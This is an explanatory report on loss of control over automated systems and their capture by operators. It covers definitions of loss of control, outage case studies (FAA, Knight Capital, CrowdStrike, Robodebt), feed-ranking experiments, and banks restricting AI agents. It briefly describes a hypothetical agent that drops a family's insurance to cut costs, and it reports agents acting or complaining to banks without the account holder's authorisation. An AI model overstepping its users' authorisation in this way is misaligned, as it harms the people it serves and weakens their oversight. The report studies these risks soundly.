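# Losing control of automated systems that run money, communications and transport, and how a few people could use them to control many

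## Which systems are meant, and what does it mean to control them?

Software now pays people's bills, picks the videos and news they see, carries their messages and, in some cities, drives them home. Loss of control over such systems, a topic in AI safety and AI governance, covers two dangers. A system may act against the people who depend on it because of a programming error, a badly chosen objective or a break-in. The people who command a system can also use it to gain power over everyone who needs it. Some safeguards against one danger make the other worse, which is a good reason to study them together.

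### One household

Two parents and their teenage daughter might use several automated services. Their bank pays the rent and the electricity bill automatically, one app carries the family's messages, a video service chooses what to play in the evening, and a driverless taxi brings the daughter home after the last bus has gone. Each service has a user, who relies on it, an operator, which runs it, and a developer, which built it. The operators and developers also rely on suppliers the family may never have heard of.

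| Service | User | Operator | Developer | Suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bills | The parents | Their bank | The firm that wrote the bank's payment software | Cloud host, mobile network, payment network |
| Messages | All three | The messaging company | The same company | Cloud host, mobile network, app store |
| Entertainment | All three | The video service | The same company | Cloud host, broadband provider, film studios |
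| Travel | The daughter | The taxi company | The firm that built the driving software | Map provider, mobile network, the bank that pays the fare |

The family is invented, but arrangements like theirs are common. The same few suppliers appear in many rows of the table. The bank appears under travel as well, because the daughter can't pay for a taxi if it freezes the account. A failure of the payment software also harms the landlord, who isn't in the table.

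In this report, an automated system is software, together with any machines it drives, that takes decisions or actions without a person approving each one. An old example is a standing instruction to a bank to pay the electricity bill on the first of the month. Because the instruction is a fixed rule, the people who set it up can list in advance everything it will do, including paying an incorrect bill and failing when the account is empty.

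Now suppose they hand the job to an AI agent, an AI system that chooses and carries out a series of actions with tools such as a browser or a bank login, and tell it to keep household costs low. Nobody can list its actions beforehand. It might compare tariffs, change the electricity supplier, hold back a payment until the last day, or drop the home insurance, which would lower monthly costs but leave the parents uninsured if there were a fire. All of these actions obey the instruction, but the parents wanted a comfortable home at a fair price and mentioned only the price. A system's objective is whatever its design or training makes it pursue, and it can differ from what its users want.

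What the agent can do about any of this depends on what it can access and what it is allowed to do with that access. *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, distinguishes affordances, the resources and opportunities through which a system can affect the world, from permissions, the authorisations to use them. The agent's connection to the bank is an affordance, and its authorisation to send up to £50 without asking is a permission. The parents can withdraw that permission and still keep the connection.

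### Control as setting and getting goals

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals "that are not a foregone conclusion" and to achieve them reliably. By this definition, being able to tell the software what to do doesn't put the family in control if it can't reliably get the results it wants, just as a good harvest doesn't feed a farmer who can't cook. The definition also excludes the sunrise, which comes whatever anyone does, and winning a lottery without cheating, which no method can achieve reliably.

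An entity, in their vocabulary, is whoever sets the goals, and a system is whatever the entity uses to reach them. The family, the bank and the taxi company are all entities, each with its own goals. A sufficiently autonomous AI agent can be an entity and a system at once. An entity must meet four requirements to be in control, and it can fail any of them separately.

It must be able to set goals and change them. Chin and colleagues give the example of a tourist who meets a traffic jam on the way to the airport. She can still save the holiday by changing the route, the flight or the destination, but she may lose all of it if she insists on the original road. Similarly, when the daughter's taxi cannot reach her, she can still get home if the app lets her change the pick-up point or if she can ring a neighbour. If her parents' agent has signed a two-year electricity contract that nobody can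 leave, the family can no longer change that one goal, though it may still be able to change its others.

The second requirement is a working loop of sensing, deciding and acting. For the rent, the parents sense by reading the balance, decide whether to pay, and act by paying. Each step can fail on its own. Sensing fails if the app shows yesterday's balance. Deciding fails if the agent keeps paying for a contract that ended in March because nothing it reads changes its decision. Acting fails if the payment arrives two days late, even when the decision was right. A late payment is easy to overlook because every part of the system worked and only the timing was wrong.

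Control also depends on capacity. In 1956 the cybernetician W. Ross Ashby stated what he called the law of requisite variety, that a system must have enough responses to meet the disturbances it faces. A heater strong enough only for an ordinary winter cannot keep a room warm in a blizzard, and neither can a powerful heater whose thermostat takes one reading a year. Chin and colleagues distinguish what a system can do from what it will do in practice. For example, a family may have a second bank account in case the first one fails, but be unable to use it because the parents have forgotten the password.

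Lastly, the goals of the parts must fit the goals of the whole. Two goals are aligned if pursuing one helps the other, misaligned if it endangers the other, and irrelevant to each other if it does neither. An agent that turns down the heating to save money is misaligned with the goal of a warm house. Parts can also conflict with one another. For example, an agent that meets its own target by cancelling the daughter's mobile data also disables her taxi app.

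These last two requirements conflict. The £50 limit keeps the agent roughly in line with what the parents want, but it also stops the agent from paying an emergency plumber on a Sunday night. Chin and colleagues regard this as a general trade-off, because rules that enforce alignment usually remove some of a system's possible responses. So no setting of the permissions is safe in every respect.

They also put the idea in symbols. Let *g* be a goal and *s* a system for reaching it, and let *f*(*g*, *s*) be "yes" when the goal is plausible and the system reaches it reliably. An entity controls *g* if it has an *s* available for which *f*(*g*, *s*) is "yes". Control defined this way is specific to a goal and need not depend on any one system. The family can control the rent but not the journey home, even though it uses one phone for both. It also keeps control of the rent if the banking app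 fails, as long as another *s* is available, such as a branch that takes cash. An alternative way of getting the same service is called a fallback.

Some theorists doubt that anyone controls a social system. Chin and colleagues discuss Watson and Brezovec, who hold that outsiders can only disturb such a system, not command it, and recommend "attunement" instead. The reply is that observing how a system behaves and shaping its conditions until it does what one wants is already a form of control, though an imperfect one. That seems right for present purposes, since a family that cannot command its bank still needs to know whether its rent will be paid.

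### Definitions of losing it

If control is relative to a person and a goal, then so is its loss, and people lose a little control every day. Most writers on AI use "loss of control" to mean something much larger. A report on emergency preparedness by the research institute RAND describes situations in which "human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI", with unintended and potentially catastrophic results. Stix and colleagues compare this with other definitions and find that they differ on whether control can be regained. In the 2025 International AI Safety Report, written by experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, loss of control involves having no clear path to regaining it. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which obliges developers to assess and reduce the risk, does not treat the loss as necessarily irreversible.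 A severe failure that engineers repair after a week could therefore count as loss of control under the code but not under the Safety Report.

The definitions also differ on how capable the AI must be. Some require superintelligence, while a bill from US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal includes behaviour as mild as operating beyond the scope its designers or operators intended. The agent that dropped the insurance might well qualify under that wording.

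Apollo Research's answer was to stop comparing definitions and compare scenarios. According to Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), the team reviewed 130 works, extracted 12 concrete scenarios and placed them on two axes. Severity covers how many people an event harms and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the harm once it has begun. The team then drew three bands:

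- Deviation causes some harm or inconvenience, but stays below the economic threshold at which US agencies treat an event as one of national consequence.
- Bounded loss of control causes great damage or suffering, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost.
- Strict loss of control is as severe as possible and permanent. Human extinction is the example.

Stix and colleagues say that the boundaries are not exact, and the scale is plainly suited to governments. A payment error that costs a family its home counts as a deviation because it affects few people. A fault that stopped wages and rents across a country for weeks, and that nobody could quickly repair, might be a bounded loss. This middle band covers everything from an expensive national emergency to almost anything short of the end of humanity. The two axes are still useful where the bands are rough, because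 a small harm that no one can stop calls for different preparations than a large harm that ends in an hour.

### Nobody in command, or somebody else

Suppose the family's account stops working on a Friday evening. The bank's software may have gone wrong in a way its engineers cannot correct, and nobody can direct the system. Or the bank may have blocked the account on purpose, or because a government ordered it to. Both cases look the same to the family: the card fails, the rent does not go out, and the daughter cannot pay for her taxi.

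The two versions are opposites from the bank's side. In the second, nothing has malfunctioned, and the bank meets all four requirements for being in control of its goal, which is to stop these customers from spending. Its software detects each attempted payment, decides to refuse it and refuses it. It has the capacity to do this all weekend, and every part of the system works towards the same end. The family, meanwhile, has lost control of nearly all of its own goals.

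Most of the definitions above leave this out. RAND's requires oversight to fail and the consequences to be unintended, but here the oversight works and someone intends the consequences. A 2025 statement from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between experts, describes AI systems "outside of anyone's control", which excludes a system that the bank controls. Apollo Research considers two triggers, misalignment and what it terms pure malfunctions, so it does not cover a system that works as a hostile operator intends. These definitions are meant to describe dangers from AI that escapes human direction, so they cover only half of the subject.

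The approach of Chin and colleagues covers the second version, because they always ask who is in control and at what level. It is not a test of whether the block is wrong. A court may have ordered it against a fraudster, and being good at achieving one's goals does not make the goals good. Some cases also don't fit neatly on one side of the division. When a thief takes over the bank's software, somebody is directing the system against its users, but the bank is a victim too. People can also lose influence without a breakdown or an adversary, through many small handovers to AI, a process known as gradual disempowerment.

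### An older worry

As early as 1960, the mathematician Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, warned in the journal *Science* about machines that act so quickly and irrevocably that people cannot step in before the action is complete. He wrote that anyone who uses such a machine had better be sure that the purpose they give it is the one they really want.

Anderson and Rainie (2006) asked 742 internet specialists about a version of this fear in the winter of 2005–06, in *The Future of the Internet II*, a survey for the Pew Internet & American Life Project. In the scenario, automation would by 2020 remove people so completely from activities such as surveillance and security that nobody would notice dangerous dependencies until they were impossible to reverse. Of the respondents, 42% agreed, 54% disagreed and 4% gave no answer. The respondents were volunteers, many of them invited by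 colleagues, and the scenario combined several claims. The 42% is therefore not an estimate of a probability, and the reasons respondents gave are more useful than the totals.

Pew Research Center's *Scenario Three* (2006) reports that many of those who disagreed were engineers and computer scientists, who often objected to the words "impossible to reverse". Fred Baker, who chaired the Internet Society's board, said people could always pull the plug. Pekka Nikander of Ericsson Research thought that no technical change was irreversible while humans kept command of the police, though he conceded that the reversal might be a social and economic collapse. On the other side, Robert Shaw of the International Telecommunication Union argued that the desire to build networks was growing faster than the science of how they fail. Gwynne Kostin of the US Department of Homeland Security recalled that,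 around the time of Hurricane Katrina, someone proposed a data standard for emergencies when there was no electricity to run it. Leigh Estabrook, a professor at the University of Illinois, partly agreed with both sides. She said people always have control but often choose to give it up, as when an airline clerk explains that the computer will not allow something.

Several respondents to Elon University's *The 2006 Survey* were more concerned about who would control the technology than about humanity losing control of it. The survey prints only a selection of the anonymous answers, so readers cannot tell how common any view was. One respondent expected humanity to keep control of its technology but feared that this control would pass to "a relatively closed oligarchy". Another worried more about unaccountable human overseers than about autonomous machines. A third would agree with the survey's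 scenario if "beyond our control" meant beyond the control of most individuals.

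## How can a programming or installation error take a whole service away from people?

A service can fail because someone installs a device wrongly, leaves old code on a server or puts a false assumption into a formula, and the software then follows its instructions. This can happen without an attacker or a badly chosen objective. How far the harm spreads depends largely on what else relies on the same network, supplier or rule.

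### A router in Arkansas

On the afternoon of Friday 13 November 2026, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the agency that runs US air traffic control, stopped departures across the country. The trouble began at a remote radio site in El Dorado, Arkansas. L3Harris, the contractor that owns and operates the FAA's telecommunications network, was replacing an old copper line there with optical fibre. The job included installing what most accounts call a router, a device that lets older parts of the network exchange data with newer ones.

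Bryan Bedford, the head of the FAA, described the sequence to a House committee on 1 December, according to WSVN's *FAA leader explains how faulty technology in Arkansas disrupted air traffic*. Technicians first tried and failed to install the device on 21 October. On 13 November it still would not configure itself properly, because the main fibre line had a fault that the technician didn't know about. He forced the installation through. The device then flooded the backup copper line with messages, and the flood spread to the older routers that carry radar and radio data around the network.

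Officials counted about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds, or only 200 to 250 a second, but the equipment receiving them was old. According to The Korea Times' *US probes why a router installation sparked mass flight grounding* (2026), the Cisco routers that L3Harris was replacing dated from 2001 and should have been retired in 2006. A radar site in Amarillo, Texas, where L3Harris had installed a new router three weeks earlier, also began flooding the network.

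Radar and radio became unreliable at 17 of the 22 regional centres that direct high-altitude traffic. According to MeriTalk's *FAA Investigates Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop*, the problem began at about 3.30 pm Eastern time and traffic resumed at 8.15 pm. L3Harris stabilised the network by blocking the two sites, and the FAA had the broadcasting function switched off on about 60 similar devices as a precaution. Operators cancelled about 12,462 flights that day, though the FAA cautioned that the stoppage didn't cause all of them. Airlines then had to reposition aircraft and crews. On the Saturday, Delta, United and American each cancelled around a quarter of their flights and JetBlue nearly 45%, according to NDTV Profit (2026). Travel Noire (2026), citing Reuters, reports more than 18,000 cancellations and 1.5 million passengers affected over three days.

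The FAA chose to ground flights because its staff could not find the cause of the fault and so had no narrower remedy. In the terms of Chin and colleagues, it gave up one goal, getting people to their destinations, to keep control of another, keeping aircraft apart. Some radar and radio worked throughout, and the roughly 3,500 aircraft already in the air landed safely.

### Whose mistake was it?

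Bedford blamed both a "bad installation" on a flawed line and a "dormant vulnerability" in the network's design. The next day Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy told senators it was "our vendor's error". KSL's *Duffy says better oversight of contractors needed* reports him as saying that L3Harris configured the device so that data went round in a loop. He also admitted that the FAA should have supervised its contractor more strictly.

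L3Harris attributes the flood to an incompatibility between two types of router, which the change from copper to fibre made worse, and it has asked "the router manufacturer" for a software modification. Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE), which owns the maker of the new device, says the device worked as the installer had configured it. AVweb's *L3Harris Says It Has Identified Cause of Nationwide FAA Outage* reports that HPE's chief executive, Antonio Neri, also said the device wasn't a router and was running multicasting, a feature that sends the same data to many recipients and that the job did not require. HPE also said that nobody had asked it to change its software. Both companies could be telling the truth if L3Harris asked Cisco instead, but L3Harris has not named the manufacturer and Cisco has not commented.

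These accounts disagree more about blame than about events. Five things could all have contributed: a broken fibre, a forced installation, an unnecessary feature, 25-year-old routers, and a network that let one remote site disturb the whole country. If any one of them had been absent, the flood might never have spread.

The inquiry is still open. WSB Radio's *FAA chief says 'bad installation' of router led to nationwide ground stop* reports that Bedford's root-cause analysis was still preliminary, but Gulf News' *How a router installation in rural Arkansas brought US air travel* reports that he called it complete. On 2 December, Duffy asked his department's inspector general to investigate L3Harris's management of the network and audit the FAA's oversight. MeriTalk's *Duffy Seeks Probe of FAA Contractor After Nationwide Ground Stop* also reports that he complained L3Harris had not handed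 over its logs, which the company disputes. The FAA has reported no sign of a cyberattack.

The technician was experienced, and L3Harris had installed the same type of device at least 68 times without trouble, so carelessness doesn't adequately explain the error. The installation took place on a busy Friday because officials believed that work at such a remote site could do little harm. The FAA had also had a warning in November 2009, when a router problem led it to adopt procedures for testing changes to the network. Bedford told the committee that he didn't think those procedures had been effective.

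### Backups that fail with the thing they back up

The flood in Arkansas travelled over the backup line, and earlier FAA failures also involved backups. In January 2023 a contractor's staff deleted files while synchronising the live database of safety notices for pilots with its backup, according to The Hill's *FAA identifies contractor involved in outage that cause nationwide ground stop*. The resulting 90-minute ground stop disrupted 11,000 flights, according to The Korea Times' *US aviation shutdown blamed on L3 Harris installed router* (2026). In 2025 two cut fibre cables took out both the primary and the secondary data paths serving the Dallas airports. CBS News' *Outdated infrastructure is to blame for hours long ground stop* reports that the FAA blamed L3Harris for not making sure that the redundancies worked.

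Two of the other services that failed in the same week of November 2026 followed the same pattern. Microsoft 365, which provides email and office software to many employers, was disrupted for 23 hours and 50 minutes from 12 November. According to Microsoft's preliminary review, summarised in EconoTimes' *Separate U.S. Technology Failures Disrupt Flights, Email and Banking* (2026), a failover moved traffic from the Teams meeting service to a gateway that also handled email. A failover is an automatic transfer of work from a troubled system to a healthy one. The gateway's software had contained a hidden defect since July, and nearly 14% of the gateway's capacity was already out of use. At the worst point, more than 80% of its servers had stopped responding. Workday, which supplies personnel and payroll software, traced its problems to its disaster-recovery environment.

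On Monday 16 November, a software bug at JPMorgan Chase delayed transactions and affected customers of other banks and of the money-transfer service Zelle. U.S. Bank said its own systems were sound but that payments involving another institution could be late. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said there was "zero evidence" that the outages were connected or that an attacker had caused them, according to The Korea Times' *Rubio says there's 'zero' information that US outages are linked* (2026). Senator Mark Warner agreed that nothing pointed to an attack, but he suspected that organisations were under a common pressure to patch many systems at once because AI now finds security holes so fast, according to CBS News' *Rubio says there's "zero evidence" recent tech outages are related*. Warner's explanation is plausible in general, but it fits the FAA case poorly. L3Harris was changing the line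 in El Dorado because the old copper connection was about to be discontinued.

The sociologist Charles Perrow offered an explanation for failures of this type in *Normal Accidents* (1984), which grew out of his study of the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. He singled out two properties of a system. Interactive complexity means that parts can affect one another in ways the designers did not foresee and the staff cannot readily see. Tight coupling means that a change in one part quickly reaches the others, leaving little time to step in. A university is complex but loosely coupled, since a lecturer who falls ill can give the lecture next week. Perrow argued that in systems with both properties, small faults will sooner or later combine into an accident, however careful the staff are. He called such accidents normal because they follow from the system's structure, not because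 they are frequent. He also warned that safety devices add more parts and connections, which may be why backups appear so often in the cases above.

Not everyone accepts Perrow's theory. Andrew Hopkins, another sociologist, has objected that complexity and coupling are hard to measure, so almost any accident can seem to fit the theory afterwards. Todd La Porte and colleagues at Berkeley studied organisations that work for long periods with very few serious accidents, including US air traffic control. The events of November 2026 partly support both sides, because the network behaved much as Perrow would have expected, but the controllers still brought every aircraft down safely.

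### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Tight coupling is most extreme in electronic trading, where software can send thousands of orders before anyone reads the first error message. Knight Capital was one of the largest traders of US shares until 1 August 2012. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) described what happened that morning in an October 2013 order.

Knight's order-routing software still contained a function called Power Peg, which the firm had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg split a customer's large order into small ones and kept sending them until a counter showed that the large order was complete. In 2005 Knight's developers moved the counter to another part of the program without retesting Power Peg. This did no harm while nobody used the function.

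In July 2012 the developers wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme aimed at small investors. To switch it on, they reused the flag (a marker attached to an order) that had once activated Power Peg. A technician copied the new code to seven of the firm's eight servers but missed the eighth, and Knight had no rule requiring a second person to check. When trading opened on 1 August, orders carrying the flag reached the eighth server, where the flag still activated Power Peg. The old function began sending orders, and without its counter it could not detect when to stop.

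While trying to fill 212 customer orders, the software made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes. Knight lost over $460 million. Its systems had sent 97 emails mentioning a Power Peg error before the market opened, but Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. In their first attempt at a repair, engineers removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, so the flag activated Power Peg on those as well.

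The SEC fined Knight $12 million under a 2010 rule that requires brokers to limit the orders their systems can send. In the previous section's terms, Knight failed first at sensing and then at deciding, and it had already lost the money by the time it could act correctly.

### One file on 8.5 million machines

Knight's error mostly hurt Knight itself, but when many organisations buy the same software, one mistake by the supplier can affect all of them. CrowdStrike, an American security company, sells a program called Falcon that monitors computers for signs of intrusion. Falcon runs in the innermost part of Windows, where a fault can crash the whole computer, and it receives frequent updates describing new threats.

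On 19 July 2024, at 04:09 UTC, CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update, Channel File 291. The company's root-cause analysis found that the file required Falcon to check 21 inputs, but the program supplied only 20. When Falcon tried to read the missing input, it read memory beyond those 20, and Windows crashed. Earlier tests had missed the error because they accepted any value for the 21st input, so the program never had to read it. CrowdStrike also sent such files to all its customers at once, without trying them on a small group first.

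CrowdStrike withdrew the faulty file after 78 minutes. Many computers that had already crashed could not receive the correction because they crashed again whenever they restarted. Staff had to go to each of these machines, start it in a restricted mode and delete the file by hand. Encrypted machines also required a recovery key. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million Windows devices were affected, less than 1% of the total. These included computers at airlines, hospitals, banks, broadcasters and emergency call centres, because organisations that provide essential services are the most likely to pay for this sort of protection. Delta alone cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days.

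Unlike the FAA failure, which passed from one part of a network to the next, the CrowdStrike failure hit organizations that had no such connection. Computers at a hospital in England and an airline in Atlanta failed together because they had all received the same faulty update.

A household can lose several services at once if they share a supplier. Suppose a family's bank, messaging app and taxi service each fail on one day in a hundred, for unrelated reasons. All three will fail on the same day about once in a million days. Now suppose that all three depend on one supplier, which fails on one day in a hundred and is their only source of trouble. Each service is as reliable as before, but the family now loses all three together several times a year. A second app doesn't help as a fallback if it uses the same supplier.

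### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt software ran for years without an outage while sending people demands for money that most of them did not owe, at least not in the amount claimed. Strictly speaking, the program had no bug, because the error was in the calculation that officials had asked it to carry out.

Working-age benefits in Australia depend on what a person earns each fortnight, but the tax office records earnings for the whole year or for a period of employment. From 2015 the government used computers to compare benefit and tax records. Where they differed and the person did not supply other evidence, the software spread the earnings recorded by the tax office evenly across the fortnights.

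Take a woman who works for the first half of the year and earns A$26,000 in 13 fortnights, or A$2,000 a fortnight. She then loses her job, claims benefit for the other 13 fortnights and correctly reports that she is earning nothing. Her annual income is A$26,000, and the software divides it by 26:

- In the 13 fortnights when she worked, it assumes A$1,000 instead of A$2,000. She claimed no benefit then, so this changes nothing.
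- In the 13 fortnights when she claimed, it assumes A$1,000 instead of zero, and she appears to have hidden A$13,000 of income.

The size of the false debt depends on the benefit rules. Under a simplified rule that withdraws 50 cents of benefit for each dollar earned above A$100 a fortnight, she would appear to have been overpaid A$450 each fortnight. Over 13 fortnights that makes a debt of A$5,850, though she reported every dollar correctly. Averaging gives the right answer for someone whose pay never varies, but people who claim benefits for part of a year have incomes that do.

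Justice Bernard Murphy of the Federal Court approved a settlement in 2021 and put the unlawful debts at no less than A$1.763 billion, claimed from about 433,000 people. The government had collected about A$751 million of it. In its July 2023 report, a Royal Commission led by Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". The commission had heard from the mothers of two young men who killed themselves after receiving debts.

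Averaging continued until November 2019, although people had complained loudly since the end of 2016. One reason is that the scheme reversed the burden of proof. The woman in the example would have had to find payslips from several years earlier to show that the government's figure was wrong. Many people paid because they couldn't do this, or because they assumed the computer must be right. Those who appealed often won, but only for themselves. Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal, ruled in 2017 that averaging alone could not establish a debt. Rulings at his level were unpublished and bound nobody else, and the government did not appeal to a level where the question would have become public. When Madeleine Masterton challenged her debt in the Federal Court in 2019, the government recalculated it to zero, which left the judge nothing to decide.

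The commission also found concealment. Government lawyers had advised in 2014 that the plan did not fit the law, but cabinet approved it in 2015 without knowing this. Departments later misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who was investigating the complaints. The budget already counted on large savings from the scheme. The scheme ended only after another claimant, Deanna Amato, brought a case that the government conceded.

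### Are such failures soon repaired?

Most outages of automated systems probably end within days, so an engineer might call them a nuisance rather than a loss of control. Four famous cases can't establish what usually happens, but they show what that view leaves out.

| Case | Time until the fault stopped | What the repair did not restore |
|---|---|---|
| FAA stoppage | Under 5 hours | Over 18,000 cancelled flights in three days |
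| Knight Capital | About 45 minutes | $460 million, and the firm's independence |
| CrowdStrike | 78 minutes to withdraw the file, over a week to revive nearly all machines | Cancelled flights and medical appointments |
| Robodebt | Over four years | Years of hardship, and lives |

The objection holds best for the FAA and CrowdStrike cases, where engineers found the source within hours and most people had their service back within days. But a fix usually removes one fault and leaves the structure that let it spread. Duffy promised senators that "this particular incident will not happen again", and he may well be right, but the procedures the FAA adopted after its router problem in 2009 did not prevent another in 2026. Recovery also relied on staff who could still do the work by hand, a skill people lose without practice.

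Knight's engineers responded about as quickly as anyone could have, but it made little difference. A repair that takes hours is too slow when software can spend a company's capital in a morning. Investors put in $400 million within days to keep the firm alive, and a rival merged with it the next year.

The objection fails for Robodebt. Grounded aircraft and blank screens are visible to everyone, and the operators of those systems were losing money every minute, so they had a strong reason to fix the fault quickly. Robodebt's victims each received a private letter, the government was collecting money from the error, and the people who wanted it to stop couldn't stop it. Refunds began in 2020, and in 2025, ten years after the first debts based on averaged income, the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation.

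## When do these systems pursue something other than what their users want?

Robodebt caused harm without a software bug, and a system can also work against its users without anyone breaking the law. It may pursue a measurable stand-in for what users want because nobody can measure that directly, or it may serve an operator whose interests differ from theirs.

### Clicks and satisfaction

Suppose a social media feed can show the daughter one of two posts. She would click on post A with probability 0.30 and regret it, which counts as a satisfaction of −1. She would click on post B with probability 0.20 and be glad of it, which counts as +1. A post that she ignores counts as zero. The ranker, the software that puts the posts in order, maximises clicks, so it shows her A. To find the satisfaction she can expect, multiply the probability of a click by the satisfaction that a click brings:

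- Post A: 0.30 × (−1) = −0.30
- Post B: 0.20 × (+1) = +0.20

If the feed made this choice 1,000 times, she would click on about 300 posts and regret them all, when she could have clicked on 200 and enjoyed them all. Clicks are usually a reasonable guide to what people like, but they are misleading here because A gets more clicks even though she regrets clicking on it.

A small change to the ranker would put B above A. If it scores each post as *p*(1 + *ws*), where *p* is the probability of a click, *s* is the satisfaction and *w* is how much satisfaction counts relative to a click, then A scores 0.30(1 − *w*) and B scores 0.20(1 + *w*), so B ranks higher when *w* is greater than 0.2. But the operator has to find out *s*, and few visitors fill in a survey, while every visit produces clicks.

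The operator may also prefer not to know about the daughter's regrets. If a click earns one cent in advertising, 1,000 showings of A bring in $3 and 1,000 showings of B only $2. A company that depends on the extra dollar has a reason to leave *w* at zero, at least until she stops using the feed, while one that had simply chosen a poor measure would want to hear about her regrets and correct the measure. The daughter can't tell from her screen whether the company made a mistake or is keeping the measure for the money.

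### What experiments on feeds have found

In April 2023, Twitter ranked tweets by predicting ten kinds of engagement, including replies, retweets and staying on a tweet for at least two minutes. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) tested how this affects which tweets users see. They recruited 806 American users in February 2023. For each person, they used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets the ranker would have shown, and they also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order.

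The tweets the ranker chose expressed more anger than the chronological ones, by 0.47 standard deviations (SD, a measure of how much the chronological tweets varied). They were also more partisan and more hostile to the reader's political opponents, by 0.24 SD each. Readers felt worse about those opponents after seeing these tweets, by 0.17 SD.

Participants also said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one. They slightly preferred the ranker's selection overall, by 0.06 SD, so engagement was not a bad guide in general. For political tweets, they preferred the chronological selection by 0.18 SD. Twitter's internal tests had found that the ranker makes people spend more time on the site. The political tweets the ranker selects therefore resemble post A in the invented example, though the effect is much milder.

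Milli and colleagues then re-ranked the same tweets, about 20 per person, by what each participant had asked for. Anger and partisanship fell, but mostly because tweets from the other side disappeared. Tweets attacking the other side were about as common as before. Stated wishes are also only a stand-in for what people want, and a poor one for anyone who would, on reflection, like to understand people they disagree with. A platform with millions of posts to choose from might do better, since this pool was small and the original ranker had picked half of it.

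These findings cover what people saw during two weeks. Several large experiments have tested whether a feed changes people's opinions over a longer period and found no effect. During the 2020 US election, Andrew Guess and colleagues, working with Meta, gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed. Over periods of up to three months, they found no significant effect on affective polarization, the dislike that supporters of one party feel for the other. Other experiments on Meta's platforms limited reshared posts, showed fewer posts from like-minded sources or removed political advertisements. They also found no effect on political attitudes.

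A newer experiment on X, formerly Twitter, suggests one reason. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) switched some users from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one, and others the other way. They studied 4,965 active American users in 2023, according to Scimex's *The algorithmic feed on X could be shifting political views toward conservatism*. People who moved to the algorithmic feed became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues that Republicans consider important, such as immigration and crime. They also became 5.5 points more likely to call the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, as the paper, *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, reports. People who moved to the chronological feed hardly changed.

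Gauthier and colleagues suggest that the algorithm led people to follow conservative activists, and that people kept following them after it was switched off. If that is right, the Meta experiments came too late, because they switched off the algorithm after it had already influenced whom people followed. But X and Facebook differ in other ways, and even on X the experiment detected no change in which party people supported. It also can't show whether anyone at X intended the algorithm's political tilt.

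The largest recent test, *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), tried to improve feeds instead of switching them off. The researchers used a browser extension to alter Facebook, Reddit and X for 9,386 people over six months around the 2024 US election. They randomly assigned each person to the platforms' usual ranking or to one of five alternatives. One alternative promoted posts that showed curiosity, compassion or reasoning, and another added news from 95 credible outlets with varied politics.

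Taken together, the alternatives narrowed the gap between how warmly people felt towards their own party and the other one by about 1.5 degrees on a 100-degree scale. That gap has grown by an average of 0.6 degrees a year in recent decades, so the change undoes about two and a half years of growth. It is tiny compared with the normal variation between people, at 0.027 standard deviations. In an earlier ten-day experiment on X, Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues moved polarizing posts down the feed and found a similar effect of 2.1 degrees.

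The alternative rankings did little harm to the platforms. Daily use fell by about 22 seconds on Facebook and 12 seconds on Reddit, and rose by 19 seconds on X. But participants' well-being did not improve and they reported slightly more bad experiences, so users did not quite enjoy the rankings that were good for relations between the parties. Stray and colleagues have not tested such a ranking across a whole platform, but they expect it would bring a larger benefit, because the extension did not reach phones and people who write posts would adapt to the new incentives.

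Laboratory evidence is consistent with the audit of Twitter. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) describes a controlled experiment in which the rankings updated as participants made their choices. Compared with a neutral ranking, one that both rewarded engagement and personalized the order increased polarization and how much extreme material participants read. Because the experiment changed both features at once, it doesn't show how much each contributed.

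There is good evidence that engagement ranking selects angrier political material than people ask for, but much weaker evidence for the popular claim that feeds have transformed what people believe. Experiments that last weeks or months would miss a slow change in beliefs, and they don't measure how ranking affects the people who write the posts.

### Agents with a bank password

A platform owns its feed and runs it primarily for its own benefit. A personal AI agent works for the customer instead, inside a system that somebody else owns. In September 2026 Meta launched Muse, an agent that can send emails, book travel, and read a user's bank balances through Plaid, a company that connects financial accounts to apps. Within weeks several large American banks had restricted outside agents.

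| Firm | What it did about outside agents | What it still allows |
|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | Blocks them from logging in with customers' passwords | Read-only data through approved providers |
| Citigroup | Blocks them from logging in or making transactions | Limited read-only data through approved providers |
| Charles Schwab | Blocks unauthorised agents, including Muse | Plans a connection for balances and research |
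| Bank of America | Restricts their access to deposits while it works out who is liable | Approved connections that read balances |
| Wells Fargo | Has not blocked them outright | Use of agents at the customer's own risk |

Morgan Stanley also began blocking outside agents, though its spokesperson said the bank had not seen any rogue agents on its platforms. The table draws mainly on National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents*.

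In most of the reported cases, customers had given an AI agent their bank username and password, which usually breaks the bank's terms. Some agents had telephoned call centres. CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* mentions cases in which an agent complained to a bank without first asking the account holder. Other agents seemed to take actions that their users hadn't authorised. But Madison Mills, an Axios reporter who helped break the story, told CBS News that the agents were largely following instructions and were not emptying accounts. No report has confirmed that a customer lost money, according to Gulf News.

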